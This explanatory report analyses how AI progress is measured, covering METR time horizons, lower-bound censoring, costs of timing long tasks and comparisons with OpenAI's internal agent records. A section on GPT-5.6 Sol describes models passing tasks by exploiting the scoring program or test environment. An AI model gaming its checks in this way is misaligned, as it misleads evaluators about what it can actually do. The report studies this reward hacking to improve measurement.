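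No measure in this section is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2. If we treat METR's interval for the AECI as a probability distribution, about 40% of it lies above 2, and this accounts only for uncertainty in the scores. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

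McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands against that policy. The analysis could help most by giving the score, date of staff access and parent model for every point on the chart. Outsiders could then leave out related checkpoints together and check for themselves whether a jump or a bend fits the data better.

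## METR's task suite at its limit and the new tasks of November 2026

METR used Anthropic's own benchmark scores in its assessment of the company. METR tests public models itself, but by the spring of 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do.

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR said the suite could still distinguish a much stronger model from existing ones, but that results in this range weren't robust enough for precise comparisons or extrapolation.

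The interval spans 2.7 doublings, or almost 11 months of progress if horizons double every four months. With so few long tasks, a single one can change an estimate considerably. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for the weaker Claude Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

### What a lower bound adds to a trend

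A lower bound can only pull a fitted line up, while an ordinary estimate can pull it up or down. Censored regression, the standard method for such data, scores a line by the probability it gives to values above the bound. Any line that passes well above the 16-hour bound therefore scores about equally well, whether it predicts 30 hours or 300.

Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in early February, a four-month doubling time predicts 17 hours for Mythos Preview at its April release, and a two-month doubling time predicts 24 hours. METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" is consistent with both, so it can't show whether the pace had doubled. It is only weak evidence against a stall at 12 hours because METR's interval starts at 8.5 hours.

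Recording a lower bound as a measurement can create a false slowdown. If three models are released four months apart with true horizons of 17, 34 and 68 hours, and the analyst records 16 hours for each, progress seems to have stopped. Leaving out every model that reaches the limit also biases the trend downwards, because a strong model is then more likely to be missing than a weak one released at the same time. It is safer to treat these results as lower bounds or to end the trend before the first of them.

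### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026 METR gave three values for the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. The difference came from how METR scored cheating, in which a model gets a pass by exploiting the scoring program or the test environment instead of doing the task. METR considered none of them robust.

METR normally runs each task six times. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score. They can count a cheating run as a failure, exclude it, or keep it as a pass.

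The suite's five tasks of 16 hours or more provide only 30 runs. Suppose a model passes 10 without cheating, passes 12 by cheating and fails 8. Its success rate is 33% if the cheating runs count as failures, 56% if they are excluded and 73% if they count as passes. The scoring choice alone can therefore move the 50% point from below the length of these tasks to well above it.

Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. If a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, excluding runs with cheating removes what would otherwise have been failures and makes the estimated time horizon too long. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model satisfies the scoring program, not how well it does the task. A fairer estimate would need new runs on tasks repaired to remove the shortcut.

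The choice affects whether the newest model appears above or below the trend, and by how much. If the time horizon doubled every four months from Opus 4.6, it would reach about 25 hours in June. For illustration, suppose eight models came out three months apart, the first seven lay exactly on a trend that doubles every four months, and Sol is the eighth. The table shows how each value changes the fit.

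| 50% horizon used for Sol | Distance from the 25-hour prediction | Doubling time of all eight models |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 1.1 doublings below | 4.6 months |
| 71 hours | 1.5 doublings above | 3.4 months |
| 270 hours | 3.4 doublings above | 2.9 months |

In the last row, 270 hours is only a minimum, so the doubling time could be even shorter. An analyst could report a slowdown, a modest speed-up or a large one from the same runs. Leaving Sol out gives a doubling time of 4.0 months in every row. Until the scoring is settled, analysts should fit a trend with a disputed point separately for each defensible value. Averaging the values would produce a horizon that corresponds to no scoring rule.

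Evaluators must apply the same rule on cheating to every model, but their choice of rule can still affect the trend. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, a strict rule lowers the end of the trend relative to a lenient one.

### Longer and more open-ended tasks

METR published its next large update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models on capabilities relevant to AI research and development, and reported time horizons and a new index, the MCI.

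The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding.

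Growth in which horizons had doubled every four months throughout would be continued exponential growth without acceleration. Showing acceleration requires comparing the pace before and after some date, as METR did for Anthropic.

Longer tasks mostly affect the horizons of the newest models, so the added tasks largely determine where the trend line ends. If their labeled lengths are double what they should be, the newest horizons could be almost double too.

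Timing people on such tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. If half the attempts failed, timing three successful attempts per task would take about six attempts and cost $48,000. Twenty tasks would cost close to a million dollars. Lee also doubts that METR could recruit enough experienced programmers, because many would have to leave their jobs for weeks. The alternative is to use experts' estimates, which are less reliable.

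An index like the ECI can be calculated without human completion times, but it still has a ceiling. The MCI is therefore useful only to the extent that its tasks still separate the models.

In October, Nguyen and Fithian recommended that anyone extending a time-horizon benchmark to longer tasks publish diagnostic plots with the horizons. METR's November update includes such diagnostics. They matter most for the longest tasks, where readers need to see whether success really falls with task length or whether a few tasks produce the whole slope.

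### Tasks that need a human judge

In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations. METR researchers scored the designs and didn't consider any of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results give some evidence of how capable current models are but little evidence of how fast they are improving. When no model produces a useful design, the test has a floor, which hides progress just as a ceiling does. A model whose designs are nearly useful gets the same result as one whose designs are hopeless. METR could measure some of this difference by having researchers rank the designs or score parts of them, provided the researchers judged older models' designs in the same way.

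Human judgement also introduces a source of error. METR staff know what evaluations they need and may have standards that few people outside the organisation could meet. Mixing in designs by human researchers, without telling the graders who wrote which, would show how strict those standards are. Grading each release would also take skilled people's time, whereas a scoring program takes almost no effort to rerun.

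Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the move towards creative tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. He thought a fuller understanding would take much more work. The new tasks broaden what METR measures, but there are no earlier results on them from which to calculate a trend.

### An outside check on the doubling time

Nine days after the update, an independent analyst examined how human completion times affect METR's trend. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in these times through to the final results instead of treating each task's length as exactly known. It also covered failed human attempts and tasks that nobody had completed.

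Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less robust:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Shift all times by the typical difference between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 either way |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons 28–47% longer |

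The last row shows why a large change in horizons can leave the trend almost intact. An increase of 28% is 0.36 doublings, and one of 47% is 0.56. Even if the oldest model had the smaller increase and the newest the larger one, the trend would gain only 0.2 doublings. At one doubling every four months, two years of growth is six doublings, so the gain would be about 3% of the total.

This adjustment also works in the opposite direction to METR's correction for noisy labels, which lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%. If both apply to that model, multiplying them gives a horizon 6–18% below the published one. They may not combine this simply, since both depend on assumptions about tasks that people rarely finish. But applying only one would give a more one-sided estimate than applying neither.

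ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, because that would require data on which people attempted which tasks. If METR did, the measured times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks. The estimated horizons of recent models would then be too low, and the true trend would be steeper, with a shorter doubling time.

The small changes in doubling time also describe the trend as a whole. They are good evidence that errors in human timing didn't create the long-run exponential, but weaker evidence that such errors didn't create a bend that depends on the last two or three models.

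### Records of work inside companies

Companies can also measure progress using the tasks their staff give AI during ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

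In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that such records contradict the benchmark trends. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Analysts' horizon estimates based on ECI scores are about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

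The difference in level has several plausible causes. METR's times come from people who are new to the task, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would reduce the gaps to factors of about 3 and 4. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas a researcher's request may depend on earlier conversations or unfinished code.

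METR and OpenAI also define success differently. METR scores most of its tasks automatically, and has found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. OpenAI counts tasks that agents complete without human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that appears complete can still contain mistakes people have to correct.

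These differences could explain a constant gap. The claim about growth matters more for a trend, and it depends on the choice of success rate. The next table shows METR's logistic curve fitted to OpenAI's two published groups of tasks, with the groups placed at their geometric midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's success rates | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
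|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 min | 133 min | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon grew nearly as fast as benchmark horizons, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, so the fitted curve became flatter. Naam may be right that growth in highly reliable work was slow, but this doesn't imply that success on long tasks also improved slowly.

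The 80% estimate is also fragile because it lies far below the two-hour tasks where these data begin, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and its doubling time less than eight months, so a slightly worse result would have made progress look much faster.

Requests that no agent could complete make high success rates even harder to interpret. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes on solvable requests, but 15% of all requests are impossible regardless of length. To reach 80% overall, the model must solve 94% of the solvable requests, so its 80% horizon falls to 7.5 minutes. Its 50% horizon falls much less, to 84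 minutes. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, no improvement in the model can produce an 80% horizon.

### When the mix of work changes

METR can give each new model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers give agents whatever work the researchers need done that month. If they assign harder work as the agents improve, the overall success rate can stay flat or fall.

In OpenAI's figures, agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The overall rate can therefore fall even as agents improve, if researchers assign them more of the harder work. Suppose the rates for monitoring and writing code were each 10 points lower a few months earlier, and researchers assigned equal numbers of both kinds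 of task. The overall rate for the two would have been 42%. If three quarters of the tasks now involve writing code, the overall rate is 38.5%.

Grouping tasks by length doesn't fully prevent this, because the mix can change within each group. Researchers' use of agents was changing quickly. The median researcher's daily use, at list prices, rose 62% from September to October, to $2,400. That increase doesn't show whether the tasks became harder. Newly delegated tasks could be easier than the old ones, which would make progress look too fast. OpenAI also changed its method between its September and November reports, so an analyst would need to recalculate the earlier months before joining the two series.

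Company records provide new data every month, even when no model beats the previous best, so they could show a slowdown sooner than benchmark trends. But the monthly data points aren't independent, because five months may cover only one or two important releases, along with changes in tools and in how researchers use them.

### How much agreement between measures is worth

Both sides of the dispute cite several measures at once. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* quotes a critic who points to exponential growth on METR's chart, the ECI and RE-Bench. These three measures are only partly independent evidence, because METR's suite includes RE-Bench tasks and the same frontier models appear in more than one of them.

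When analysts convert between METR's time horizons and the ECI, the two measures agree partly because of how the conversion was derived. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year, which gives 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. That is close to METR's pace, but the rule came from models with scores on both measures, so it should roughly reproduce that pace. A real test would compare the rule's predictions for stronger models with their measured horizons, but the old suite couldn't measure those horizons precisely enough.

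Running more tests on one model also can't replace testing more models. Suppose a new model's measured distance from the trend varies because of test error and real differences between releases, which are independent and each have a standard deviation of half a doubling. One test of one model then has a standard deviation of 0.71 doublings. Averaging five independent tests of that model reduces this only to 0.55, whereas testing five models once each reduces the uncertainty in their average distance to 0.32. Five tests that agree can make it very likely that a model is unusually good, but they don't show whether its successors will be.

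Naam extrapolated the benchmark side of his June-to-October comparison, because METR had no robust time horizon for either Mythos Preview or GPT-5.6 Sol. His result is therefore better evidence against forecasts that apply the benchmark trend to company work than against METR's measurements of its own tasks. OpenAI could test the difference in growth directly by keeping a fixed sample of its researchers' requests, rerunning it on each new model, and having the same people judge the results.
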